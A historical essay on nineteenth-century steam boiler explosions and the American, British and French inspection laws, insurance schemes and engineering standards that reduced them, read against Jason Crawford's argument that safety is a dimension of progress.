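# Steam boiler explosions, the ASME code and the argument that safety comes through progress

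## The claim that safety is part of progress, and why boilers explode

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire heats water to make steam under pressure. Boilers powered the mills, locomotives and riverboats of the nineteenth century, and their explosions killed thousands of people. In 1880 alone, 170 boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to an insurance company's count published in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* in March 1881. Sawmills and other woodworking mills had 47 of these explosions, more than any other type of business. Explosions on that scale ended long ago, with help from engineers, legislators and insurers. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a code of rules for building boilers, which states and cities later wrote into law.

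Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology and founded the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes the idea of progress, holds that making a technology safer is part of technological progress rather than something that slows it. If he is right, the history of boiler safety should support the claim.

### Crawford's argument

The argument appears most fully in "Towards a philosophy of safety", an essay that Crawford sent to newsletter subscribers in September 2022 as part of The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*. It begins by defining a safer technology as, other things being equal, a better one, so improving safety is progress in the same sense as improving speed or cost. In Crawford's view, people who set safety against progress define progress too narrowly by leaving safety out of it.

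Crawford supports the claim with examples from the history of inventions. Engineers devised the locomotive air brake and the building sprinkler mainly for safety, and older machines gained safety features as they matured. The most useful example is drug testing. A century ago, makers sold new drugs with little or no testing. Today a drug goes through years of trials, which cost money and delay its release. Crawford still counts the trials as pharmaceutical progress, because knowing whether a drug poisons people is part of being good at making drugs.

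People have to make safety a goal and engineer for it. Halting progress would not protect them, since fire, famine and disease existed before machines did. Crawford writes that safety also requires more than devices, including standards and protocols, training, law, systems for reporting near misses, and incentives that reward safety. Any single measure can fail, so the measures have to overlap, which engineers call defense in depth.

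Most safety measures so far came after people had died and someone had worked out why. The last step in Crawford's argument is that this has to change as technology grows more powerful, because the damage from a first mistake grows too (nuclear weapons are one example, and advanced AI may be another). Foresight has limits. At first nobody suspected that X-rays were harmful, because nobody could see or feel them. People also ignore good warnings, as doctors did when Alexander Fleming predicted that bacteria would become resistant to penicillin.

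Readers had already challenged this point when Crawford posted the essay as a *Draft for comment*. One quoted the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that safety comes from learning from error, so making trials too difficult prevents the lessons as well as the accidents. Crawford largely agreed, but replied that an existential catastrophe leaves no way to learn or recover, and that worse risks need more planning beforehand. Boilers fit Wildavsky's argument well. An explosion could kill a crew or people across a whole street, but it left fragments and witnesses to learn from, and there were always other boilers to which the lessons could be applied.

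Crawford concedes that safety trades off against speed and cost, and that societies get the trade-off wrong in both directions, spending too much on airport screening, for instance, and perhaps too little on keeping pathogens inside laboratories. But Crawford adds a point from economics, that a trade-off constrains only those who already get the most out of the technology they have. A new technology can improve everything at once, as the light bulb did when it gave better light than gas and started fewer fires. Crawford also accepts bans on research if they are narrow or temporary. Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous could justify a narrow ban. The model for a temporary one is the pause of about eight months that genetic engineers observed around the 1975 Asilomar conference while they worked out safety procedures. Crawford rejects a ban on a whole field or a general slowdown.

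In the *Draft for comment*, Crawford called safety "a part of progress, not something opposed to it", and saw no reason to stop improving it while any risk remained. A commenter replied that safety has diminishing returns, like anything else, and that the idea that "every little bit helps" leads to bad regulation. Crawford then changed "part" to "dimension" and added the discussion of trade-offs.

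Crawford's earlier statements seem to conflict with *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a book that Crawford finished posting online in 2025 and that MIT Press is to publish in revised form. In a chapter on solutionism, Crawford denies that there is a trade-off between safety and progress. Solutionism is Crawford's name for admitting a technology's risks early and working to solve them, as opposed to complacency or defeatism. The two positions are compatible if safety counts as progress, because a slower and safer way of testing drugs then exchanges one kind of progress for another, with no overall sacrifice of progress. But this only changes how we describe the trade-off. A mill owner who has to buy thicker plate, or run the engine at lower pressure, still bears the cost. To find out whether that cost was worthwhile, and whether better boilers soon made it unnecessary, we have to study the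 boilers rather than the definition of progress.

Some of the best examples for opponents of caution come from the history of steam. On the blog The Roots of Progress, Crawford recalls a commenter in 1820s Britain who hoped Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour, even though no passenger locomotive service existed anywhere yet. Crawford understands why people who favor technology came to see safety as the enemy, but he thinks they are wrong.

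### Boilers in Crawford's writing

Boilers hardly figure in any of this. In the 2022 essay, Crawford remarks that "steam engines got pressure valves", and later names pressure valves, seat belts and smoke alarms as inventions that help but are not enough. The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, from January 2026, lists "boiler explosions" first among a few risks that technology created, ahead of carcinogens and ozone depletion. The Roots of Progress' essay on factory safety, *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, has one sentence on high-pressure boilers, "which could explode", alongside its descriptions of unguarded belts and swinging cranes. A reader with a background in reinsurance suggested boilers to Crawford as a case of progress solving a problem it had created, citing the 1865 explosion of the steamboat Sultana and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

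The suggestion was apt because Crawford often writes about insurance. In the factory essay, the turning point is a change in liability law. Before the 1910s, an injured American worker had to sue for compensation, and by one estimate only one in eight who sued got anything. Under workers' compensation, the employer paid for every injury on a fixed scale, whoever was at fault. Premiums rose as much as fivefold, companies hired safety engineers, and insurers sent inspectors. In the steel industry, injuries per million hours worked fell by 88 percent between 1907 and 1939. Crawford acknowledges that shorter hours and having fewer new workers contributed to the decline. After accounting for those factors, the historian Mark Aldrich credits safety technology and practice with roughly halving injury rates between 1926 and 1945. Crawford is mostly critical of direct regulation in this period, because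 states typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand shops and juries of fellow manufacturers often let offenders off.

The closest Crawford has come to a boiler history is his account of Underwriters Laboratories. Electric light and heat could rid buildings of open flames, but at first they made fires more common because the wiring and fittings were shoddy. Fire insurers, who paid for the damage, set up a laboratory to study fire safety and to test and certify products. Buyers came to look for its label, and still do. In The Roots of Progress' *What I've been reading, July–August 2023* (2023), Crawford reports finding the mark on a paper shredder at home and calls the general lesson "the unreasonable effectiveness of insurance". *No silver bullet*, though, discusses the laboratory alongside hydrants, sprinklers, professional fire brigades and building codes, so the fire story does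 not show what insurers could have managed alone. Boilers are a somewhat better check on this, because in the United States federal law covered them decades before specialist insurers did.

### How a boiler works

A common type of boiler in the period was a horizontal cylinder of riveted iron plates, called the shell, closed at each end by a head. The fire burned underneath, or sent its hot gases through tubes that ran through the water. Water filled most of the shell, steam collected in the space above it, and a pump added water to replace what boiled away.

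Two fittings were supposed to show the attendant whether the boiler was safe. The safety valve is a disc held over a hole in the boiler by a spring or a weighted lever. When the steam pushes up harder than the spring or lever pushes down, the disc lifts and steam escapes until the pressure falls. A disc of four square inches set to open at 100 pounds per square inch (psi) needs 400 pounds of force on it. An engineer who wanted more power could add weight so that the valve opened at a higher pressure. The water gauge is an upright glass tube connected to the boiler above and below the waterline, so the water in the glass stands level with the water inside. Mud in the lower connection can make it read wrong.

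What makes a boiler so destructive is mostly the water. At atmospheric pressure water boils at 212°F. At 100 psi on the gauge, which means 100 psi above the atmosphere, it does not boil until about 338°F. Steam tables put the heat in a pound of water at that temperature at about 309 British thermal units (Btu), against 180 Btu in a pound at 212°F. If the shell opens, the pressure drops to that of the atmosphere and the water has 129 Btu per pound too many to stay liquid. Boiling a pound of water at 212°F takes about 970 Btu. The share that turns to steam is therefore

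(309 − 180) / 970 ≈ 0.13

or about 13 percent, and it does so almost at once. A cubic foot of the hot water weighs some 56 pounds, so it yields more than 7 pounds of steam, which needs about 200 cubic feet of room. A cubic foot of the steam that was already in the boiler weighs only a quarter of a pound. This is also why a hydrostatic test, in which an inspector fills a boiler with water and pumps it above working pressure to see whether it holds, is fairly safe. If a boiler full of cold water gives way, it leaks or splits, and nothing flashes to steam.

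### Four ways to burst

Whether the shell opens depends on a short formula. The steam tries to stretch the cylinder like a hoop, and the pressure that will burst it is

p = 2 · t · S · e / D

where t is the thickness of the plate, S the strength of the metal, D the diameter of the shell, and e the strength of the lengthwise seam as a fraction of that of solid plate. Take a shell 48 inches across, of quarter-inch wrought iron that breaks at 45,000 psi. A single row of rivets leaves the seam with about 56 percent of the plate's strength. This boiler should burst at about 260 psi. If its working pressure, the highest at which it may run, is 100 psi, then its factor of safety (bursting pressure divided by working pressure) is 2.6. The main ways of failing each eat into that margin from a different side.

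Excess pressure is the simplest. The valve sticks, or someone has loaded it down, and the steam climbs toward 260 psi.

Low water reduces S. Iron with fire on one side and boiling water on the other stays only slightly hotter than the water, which carries the heat off. If the level drops and leaves a heated plate dry, the plate can reach red heat, at which iron has lost most of its strength, and ordinary working pressure will then bulge or tear it. Water that comes back over the hot metal does further harm. Design World's account of the Sultana describes water that was already too low shifting about in the boilers and splashing onto hot spots, with a surge of pressure each time. A square foot of quarter-inch iron weighs about ten pounds, and in cooling from red heat it can boil off roughly a pound of water. The effect on pressure depends on how much plate is bare and how much room the steam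 has.

Corrosion reduces t by thinning plates generally and by cutting narrow trenches into them, a fault known as grooving. Farm Collector reports that railroads checked for it by pulling every tube out of a locomotive boiler every four years, sandblasting the inside and measuring the depth of the grooves, which was a major expense. In the example above, a groove through half the plate along the seam would lower the bursting pressure to about 130 psi, and neither the valve nor the gauge would show any sign of it.

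Bad seams reduce e, and the worst were lap seams, in which one plate overlaps the other. The shell is not quite round at such a joint, so it bends a little whenever the pressure changes. Years of bending can start a crack between the plates, where an inspector cannot see it from either side. The remedy was the butt-strap joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under covering strips and the shell stays round.

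In practice, an explosion could combine several causes. After a boiler blew up in Liberty Street, Pittsburgh, the coroner's jury blamed both a defective angle iron in the head and a shortage of water, and the district's federal steamboat inspector agreed, according to a nineteenth-century report in Scientific American. People at the time mostly blamed the attendant. Scientific American's 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* attributed most explosions to "criminal neglect" and comparatively few to faults of construction. A period guide for threshing engineers, quoted in Farm Collector, likewise calls for a man who knows that his safety valve works and that he has plenty of water.

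They may have been right about the proportions, but the diagnosis resembles one that Crawford criticizes in the factory essay, where owners blamed accidents on workers' "carelessness" and so never looked for causes they could fix. It also doesn't explain some of the hardest cases. Farm Collector reprints an *American Machinist* report on an explosion in Rochester, New York, that killed an insurance inspector named Shields. He had come to check the gauges and safety valves, and had been chatting with the boiler tender for less than five minutes when the boiler burst, with no hiss of steam beforehand. Someone had inspected the inside of the boiler some time before. The fragments showed a fracture along one side of the shell.

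A careful attendant with a good valve and a clear gauge could guard against excess pressure and low water. He could do very little about a groove or a hidden crack. Protection against those had to come from whoever chose the plate, designed the seam, set the working pressure and decided when to condemn an old boiler. This fits Crawford's view that devices need standards and law behind them. It is less clear that people had to wait for accidents to learn what the standards should be. In 1817 a British parliamentary committee recommended that makers use wrought iron instead of cast iron or copper, that boilers be inspected and tested, and that each have two safety valves loaded to no more than a third of the test pressure, with penalties for exceeding that limit.

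## Steamboat explosions and the first federal safety laws, 1816–1871

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came on June 9, 1816, when one end of a boiler on the *Washington* blew out near Marietta, Ohio, and scalded most of the crew. Over the next three decades 185 steamboats exploded on western rivers and 45 in the rest of the country, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. In 1817 Philadelphia's city council consulted experts and called for two safety valves on each boiler, one of them locked, and for pressure tests like those gunmakers used on barrels. The state legislature ignored the proposal. Alabama passed an inspection law in 1826 and other western states followed, but a state could regulate only travel within its own borders.

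### The Franklin Institute experiments

In February 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up at Memphis, killing perhaps sixty people. The House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. His two investigators learned little from steamboat owners, who told them that explosions were none of the government's business. That August Ingham read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and manufacturers, was studying the same problem. Its committee could not afford experiments and planned to rely on questionnaires. Ingham offered to pay for experiments, and the roughly $1,500 that followed was, according to Invention & Technology, the first federal money for private research.

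Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the work from 1831 to 1836. The team built a small glass boiler to watch the water inside, and an iron one a foot across and three feet long. They burst other boilers in an abandoned quarry. One exploded even though the team raised the pressure slowly, which contradicted western boatmen's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion. The team also showed that water in an overheated boiler did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which disproved a theory that the hydrogen caused the explosions.

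They also tested the belief that water pumped into very hot steam would flash and burst the boiler. The pressure fell instead, and it fell further as they added more water, because the steam gave up its heat to the water. The committee's report did treat water landing on red-hot plate as a real danger, according to Jansen's biography *Alexander Dallas Bache* (2011). The report also warned that when a boat leaned to one side, water could drain from the boilers on the high side.

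Bache did not expect firemen or engineers to learn the physics of steam, and concluded that the law would have to enforce safe procedures. The report therefore ended with a draft bill for Congress, which included licenses, inspections, and a safety valve that the engineer could not reach.

Few of the people who ran boilers saw any of this. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the Institute published the findings in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. The findings did not circulate widely until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long abstracts of the old one. Even then some engineers were not interested. According to *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), in December 1850 an engineer on the Knoxville turned down a pamphlet on explosions, saying that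 he understood his business, and the boat blew up the same day.

### The Act of 1838

Congress did little with the draft bill until the Moselle disaster. On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the Moselle, reputedly the fastest steamboat on the rivers, exploded together near Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the dead at 81, while Langlois and colleagues give 151. The Senate had already passed a steamboat bill that winter, and the House now acted too. In July Congress passed an *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* on steam vessels, the first federal safety regulation.

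Under this Act, federal district judges named the inspectors. A boat's owner had to have the boilers inspected every six months and paid each inspector $5. These fees were an inspector's only income from the work, which gave him a reason not to be strict. He certified that the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act did not define those words or require any test. According to Jansen, Congress had cut a hydrostatic test from the bill. Without a pressure test, even an honest inspection found little.

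Congress relied more on punishment. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years at hard labor for manslaughter. In a lawsuit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few people sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

One of the Act's rules did address a real cause of explosions, the loss of boiler water when a boat stopped. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pump that fed the boilers ran off the main engine and stopped with it, while the fires kept boiling the water away. The Act required crews to open the safety valve at every stop. This held the pressure down, but the escaping steam lowered the water further while the pump was off.

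The "doctor pump", which steamboat owners adopted widely in the years before 1852, was a better solution because it could feed the boilers while the boat stood still. Until then, a crew could make a stop safer only by letting the steam down, and then had to spend time raising it again. With a doctor pump they could keep both the steam and the water up, a good example of Crawford's point that a new technology can remove a trade-off. Around 1850 boats also gained clearer glass water gauges, and boilermakers replaced cast-iron boiler heads with wrought-iron ones.

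### The Act of 1852

In August 1852 Congress amended the law to require inspectors to give every boiler a yearly hydrostatic test at one and a half times its working pressure. The Act's standard was a new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch plate, with an allowed working pressure of 110 psi. The Act required inspectors to rate other boilers by comparing their strength with that of the standard one, although Langlois and colleagues describe 110 psi as an absolute ceiling.

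The formula for bursting pressure shows how much the test could catch. With the same iron and single-riveted seam as in the earlier example, the standard boiler should burst at

2 × 0.25 × 45,000 × 0.56 / 42 = 300 psi

and the test took it to 165 psi. A boiler therefore had to lose about 45 percent of its strength before it failed. That is a coarse filter, but it could expose a deep groove or a bad crack that neither the inspector nor the engineer could see.

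Under the Act, the government now paid the inspectors, and nine supervising inspectors oversaw the local boards. Engineers needed a yearly license and could lose it for negligence or for hiding a defect. Anyone who deliberately weighed down a safety valve faced a $200 fine and up to eighteen months in prison. Inspectors could put one valve out of the crew's reach if they thought it necessary. Boats needed a way to feed their boilers "whether such vessel is in motion or not". In return, at the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

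Enforcement was uneven from the start. Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that the inspectors in one district were not holding owners to the new law. The Treasury also promoted the Evans safety guard, which drew on Bache's research and used an alloy that melted when a boiler overheated. Hundreds of boats had one by 1855, but it apparently did not work well. According to Bernhardt, engineers called the guards "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and their resistance had ended the program by the early 1860s.

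### Did the laws make steamboats safer?

The historian John Burke argued in 1966 that the unregulated system had failed. He wrote that mounting deaths and the efforts of scientists and engineers slowly weakened the belief that an owner's self-interest would protect the public. White doubts that Americans changed their minds about regulation in general, and attributes the laws to fear of sudden, random death.

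Langlois and colleagues question whether the system was failing at all. They estimated explosions per million person-miles (one person carried one mile) on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. Their figures work out to 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852, but traffic grew fortyfold between those years. Newspapers had more explosions to report even though the risk to each traveler had fallen. By the 1840s, a passenger's risk per mile of dying in a boiler explosion was roughly comparable to the risk of dying in a car accident in much of the twentieth century.

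To separate the effect of the laws from the general improvement, the economists used a regression. They assumed the explosion rate fell by a steady percentage each year, adjusted for the age of the fleet and for crowding, and tested whether the rate dropped below that trend once a law was in force. They found no detectable effect from the 1838 Act. After the 1852 Act, explosions were about 65 percent below the trend and deaths about 83 percent below. When they instead dated the law to 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared, which is some evidence that the change began around 1852.

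They also extended the pre-1852 trend to estimate what might have happened without the law. Over the eight years from 1853 to 1860, the sum of the yearly explosion rates was 63 percent below the projection, or about 47 explosions instead of about 130. The gap narrowed from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent in 1860, which would fit a law that sped up improvements that were coming anyway.

This is decent evidence that the 1852 Act helped, but it rests on 36 yearly figures, only eight of them from after the law. The paper is also a first draft with some slips. For example, it reports a result of 5.31 for one test of whether the pattern changed after 1852, but its own figures give about 3.9, which is still above the 2.71 needed for significance. A regression of this kind also can't fully separate the effect of the law from that of the doctor pumps and better gauges that arrived at about the same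 time.

The assumption of a steady trend matters most. Person-miles are the right measure of a passenger's risk, but a boat that carries twice as many people halves its explosions per person-mile without having safer boilers. The paper's data also allow a comparison with the tonnage of the fleet:

| Years | Explosions | Per billion person-miles | Per 100,000 tons of steamboats, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
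| 1825–29 | 17 | 38 | 19 |
| 1830–33 | 25 | 31 | 19 |
| 1834–38 | 53 | 23 | 18 |
| 1839–43 | 39 | 10 | 9 |
| 1844–48 | 60 | 10 | 11 |
| 1849–52 | 52 | 7 | 9 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 2 | 3 |

Measured by tonnage, the rate barely improved before 1838. It then halved, stayed level through the 1840s, and fell by two-thirds after 1852. This is better evidence for Burke, and perhaps even for the 1838 Act. But tonnage is also a biased measure, because boats became faster and ran on more days of the year, so each ton did more work. The drop after 1838 also came just after the Franklin Institute's reports, and around when western steamboat engines settled into a standard design. Inspections that cost $5 and included no test are unlikely to have caused much of that drop.

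Langlois and colleagues' clearest result is the drop after 1852, which they credit especially to the hydrostatic test. They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. That is possible, but their regression includes no measure of the research.

### The Sultana

The data stop five years before the worst steamboat disaster in American history, that of the Sultana in April 1865. The boat was carrying Union soldiers home from Confederate prison camps. ASME's *The Greatest Maritime Disaster in U.S. History* reports that it reached Vicksburg with one boiler bulging and leaking. Replacing the boiler would have taken three or four days. The captain was short of money, and the government was paying well for each soldier carried, so he had the boiler patched instead, with plate thinner than the original wall. As many as 2,300 soldiers then crowded onto a boat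 with room for 376 passengers.

Two days later, on April 27, three of the four boilers burst just above Memphis. Hot coals landed among the sleeping soldiers and the boat burned. ASME estimates that 1,500 to 1,900 people died. By the economists' data, all the boiler explosions on western rivers from 1853 to 1860 killed about 580 people, less than half of even the lower estimate.

The cause remains in dispute. The thin patch is an obvious possible cause, but it was on only one of the three boilers that burst, so the first explosion would have had to set off the others. The other main theory is that water splashed onto overheated plates. The crowding had made the boat top-heavy, and when it rolled, water could run out of the higher boilers and back again because all four were connected. Both the patch and the rolling could have contributed. Bache's report had described the danger from rolling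 29 years earlier.

The Sultana was already subject to the 1852 Act, which barred inspectors from approving a boiler with dangerous workmanship and required engineers to point out defects. The Act also set a penalty of the fare plus ten dollars for each passenger beyond the number allowed by the inspection certificate. If that limit covered soldiers under a government contract, the Sultana's owners could have owed more than $19,000 on top of the fares, but only if somebody sued. Although the Act required inspectors to check boats as they came and went, it had not set up a local inspection board at Vicksburg or Memphis. The disaster is therefore weak evidence that the safety standards were too low, and much stronger evidence that nobody with the power to stop the boat was checking it when it mattered.

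### Central control

Congress tightened the standards fifteen months after the Sultana disaster. Its *Act further to provide for the Safety of the Lives of Passengers* capped working pressure at 150 psi on every boat and required a locked safety valve. New boats with four or more boilers had to divide them into two groups that did not share water, which would limit the kind of surge that people suspected on the Sultana. Inspectors had to post a bond for the proper performance of their duties and could not belong to associations of steamboat owners, masters, pilots or engineers.

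The larger change in enforcement came in February 1871, when Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board* steam vessels. Its inspection rules covered freight boats as well as passenger boats. Unqualified local inspectors lost their posts, and new ones needed the approval of the district's supervising inspector. The supervising inspectors, meeting as a national board, could now set detailed equipment rules with the Treasury's approval. Each boat had to carry a locked instrument that recorded every time the steam went over the limit, so inspectors could detect violations they had not witnessed. A supervising inspector-general, whose duties and $3,500 salary appear in *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, ran the service. None of these laws applied to boilers on land.

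## Insurance inspection and the ASME boiler code, 1854–1915

In 1869 Scientific American estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on the water, and that those on land had almost no state supervision. Regular inspection of factory boilers began in Britain as a private business.

### The Manchester association and its rivals

After a disastrous explosion in 1854, the engineer William Fairbairn persuaded a group of Manchester manufacturers to form an association that would pay inspectors to examine their boilers. It opened formally in January 1855 with 271 members, who paid £2 to join and thirty shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn wanted safer steam, but he also hoped to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", as Bartrip recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The inspectors could only give advice, and the association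 paid nothing if a boiler burst. Fairbairn thought insurance would make owners careless.

Most owners preferred to be insured. Fressoz writes in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* that the association's chief engineer left in 1859 to help found a company that sold the first policies against boiler explosions. In 1864 the association gave in to this preference and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

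The insurers mostly sold inspection. For each boiler, the company charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance. Finding a thin plate cost less than paying for an explosion, so insurers' engineers typically visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler on one of those visits. They noted how far corrosion had gone and proposed repairs. The premium depended mainly on the boiler's age.

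An insurer's incentive to inspect depended on the sum insured. Bartrip notes that some owners took out a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get cheap inspection, and that an insurer with so little at stake did not always inspect. Inspectors also had no power to shut down a dangerous boiler. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that the firm could only refuse to renew the policy, and that some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, occasionally with disastrous results. Another witness from the company estimated that fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of the total, had any independent inspection.

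### French standards and British insurers

France started from the opposite end. In 1823 the interior minister, who had heard of explosions in England and the United States, decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists objected, and the Academy of Sciences worked out a compromise. Each boiler had to have a safety valve beyond the workers' reach and plates of an alloy that would melt if the boiler got too hot, and a state mining engineer checked it once a year. From 1828 a formula also fixed the thickness of the shell:

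t = 0.018 · d · (n − 1) + 3

where t is the thickness in millimeters, d the diameter in centimeters and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler 48 inches across, working at 100 psi, needed plate about 18 millimeters (0.7 inch) thick, nearly three times the quarter-inch plate in the earlier example. The mining engineers examined only the outside of a boiler, so the rule had to provide enough metal at the start to allow for years of wear.

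By Fressoz's figures, Britain and France both had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers in the 1860s, but insured British boilers had only about two. If a fifth of British boilers were insured, the uninsured ones must have averaged about seven. Some of that gap probably reflects which firms bought insurance. A witness told the parliamentary committee that the firms paying for inspection kept their boilers in good order anyway.

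British deaths from boiler explosions fell from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 31 a year in 1882–85, although the number of boilers grew by at least a third. Fressoz credits the insurers, who by then covered about half of all boilers. Bartrip argues that private inspection never controlled explosions, because it was voluntary, and points to other changes: makers replaced wrought iron with mild steel, drilled their rivet holes and riveted by machine, and from 1880 employers were more often liable for injuries. The insurers probably deserve part of the credit, but the national totals cannot show how much.

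Insurance companies also helped to prevent compulsory inspection of the boilers they did not insure. In 1869 directors of one company went to London to lobby against a bill that would have required inspection, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it without a debate. The law Parliament passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

The French rules had drawbacks too, though perhaps not the ones industrialists complained of. In 1860 French boilermakers said that British rivals could undercut them by 30 to 40 percent, but they blamed expensive materials and small workshops, not the safety standards. The thickness rule may even have encouraged a better design. Since the required thickness rose with the diameter, a boiler that heated water inside many narrow tubes could use much thinner metal than one with a single large shell. The French engineer Julien Belleville developed such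 a boiler after 1850 and advertised it as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy chose it for its cruisers. Fressoz thinks the French emphasis on thickness played an important part in this. If so, the case supports Crawford's view that safety can drive a technology forward, here through a government rule.

France dropped the thickness rule and the yearly state inspection in 1865, and its owners set up associations on the Manchester model. Later figures therefore compare two systems that were growing alike. Fressoz gives these rates for 1882–92, of which the British ones are less certain because nobody had counted the country's boilers:

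| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers, per year | Deaths per 10,000 boilers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

### Hartford Steam Boiler

The United States did have a specialist insurer by then. In 1857, young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, had formed a discussion group called the Polytechnic Club. Members often discussed boiler explosions and debated whether insurance could give owners a reason to accept inspection. They founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company on June 30, 1866, according to the company's own history.

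That was fourteen months after the Sultana disaster, which may have made the first policies easier to sell, but the idea was older. The club was by then eight years old, and the company's history mentions the Sultana only as background. An earlier explosion in Hartford is at least as likely an influence. *Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital* recounts how a boiler burst at the Fales & Gray railroad-car factory in March 1854 and killed 16 workers. InsuranceNewsNet's *How A Deadly Factory Explosion In 1854* traces Connecticut's boiler inspection law, passed a decade later, to the same event. The founders also had a British model to copy, and they studied the English companies' experience when they set their prices.

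Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the business's fiftieth anniversary in 1916, explains that Hartford at first charged between 1 and 1.5 percent of the sum insured each year. Until the early 1880s the rate rose with boiler pressure, so the owner of a plant with $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year at 80 psi and up to $60 at higher pressures.

About half of all premiums went to inspection. From 1906 to 1915 Hartford's inspectors reported 1,685,920 defects and classed 184,240 of them as dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 2,718 cases of grooving and 1,489 overloaded safety valves, the kinds of fault that earlier generations had learned about from wreckage. The company also issued specifications for building boilers and kept a national record of explosions.

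The 1880 count of 170 explosions came from that record. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year, more than 2,000 over the society's first decade, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. The last two figures work out to roughly 20 explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, which agrees with the table.

Insurance achieved much less in America, Fressoz says, because Hartford failed to attract enough customers and many American boilers ran in sawmills scattered through forests, with poor machinery and little supervision. Many of the boilers that most needed inspection were also the most expensive to inspect. Fitch notes that an inspector travelling in the South or West got through far less work for the same salary than one in the crowded North, and that small plants cost more per boiler.

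### The Grover shoe factory

The boiler that did most to change American law stood in a modern shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, owned by R. B. Grover & Company. Hartford had inspected and insured the boiler since it was new in 1891. It was 72 inches across and made of 3/8-inch plate, with double-riveted lap seams. On December 28, 1904, an inspector examined the inside and pronounced it safe. The factory then ran on another boiler until March 19, when the engineer fired this one up again.

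The boiler exploded shortly before eight the next morning. Its main part flew 211 feet, and a wing of the factory with about 200 people in it collapsed. The collapse broke the sprinkler pipes, and broken gas pipes fed a fire that killed many of those trapped. Fifty-eight people died and 117 were injured, according to *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), which Hartford published in The Locomotive the following month. ASME's histories date the explosion to March 10, but Hartford's report and the local historian Canavan's *The Grover Disaster* give March 20.

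This time few people blamed the engineer. The boiler had a plug designed to melt if the water fell too low, and searchers found it intact. The metal had split along a lengthwise seam, and The Locomotive concluded that a crack had grown from the hidden surface where the two plates overlapped. Such a crack would not leak until it broke through the plate or into a rivet hole. Hartford had an obvious interest in calling the fault undetectable, but at the inquest two state inspectors and three insurance inspectors agreed that no known test would find such a crack. The district attorney said that whoever had devised this type of boiler was the person morally responsible.

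Canavan offers another explanation, that the company had added a fourth floor to a factory whose boiler was meant to serve three. Extra demand for steam does not strain a shell unless the pressure also rises, so this explanation is weaker than the crack. Some steam enthusiasts discussing The Locomotive's article blame punched rivet holes, because punching hardens the surrounding metal and helps cracks start. That could explain why many lap seams lasted for decades without trouble, though an inspector would still have been unable to tell the good seams from the bad.

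Engineers already knew that lap seams were dangerous. The *American Machinist* article on the Rochester explosion, which Farm Collector dates to December 1897, described a lap-seam crack in a plate cut from a working boiler that people had believed to be sound. Yet Hartford kept insuring boilers with such seams. An insurer that refused them all would probably have lost many customers to competitors.

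Insurers also had little of their own money at risk. Fitch reports that until a few years before 1916, underwriters considered about $5,000 of cover per boiler a proper average. The Brockton explosion killed 58 people and caused about $250,000 in property losses. Insurers had good reason to look for faults in each boiler, but much less reason to force a whole industry to change its design. Workers' compensation laws later increased the amount insurers had at risk, and by 1916 a single policy might cover several hundred thousand dollars.

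### From state rules to a national code

Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and a five-member Board of Boiler Rules wrote the technical requirements. (ASME dates the board to 1906 and says it assembled the board, but this was a state body.) In Ohio, steam engineers had sought an inspection law for years, and two recent bills had failed. Dealers were said to be bringing in old boilers that other states had banned, using fresh paint and tar to hide their condition. The Ohio legislature acted in 1911, only after three boilers exploded at a sheet-metal plant in Canton in May 1910 and killed at least fifteen people. According to Farm Collector, it was illegal to build a lap-seam boiler in Ohio from July 1912.

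State rules created a new problem for manufacturers, because a boiler legal in one state might not be legal in the next. Charles Gorton, who campaigned for uniform laws, described a boiler that carried twenty-two state stamps. He joked that with two more, the makers "would have had to build an extension on the boiler", a remark Brennan quotes in *The History of the National Board*. So although some manufacturers resented any limit on pressure, others wanted a single standard. ASME recounts that Edward Meier, the head of a boiler company, proposed one in 1911 as the society's president. The society gave the job to a committee under John Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board.

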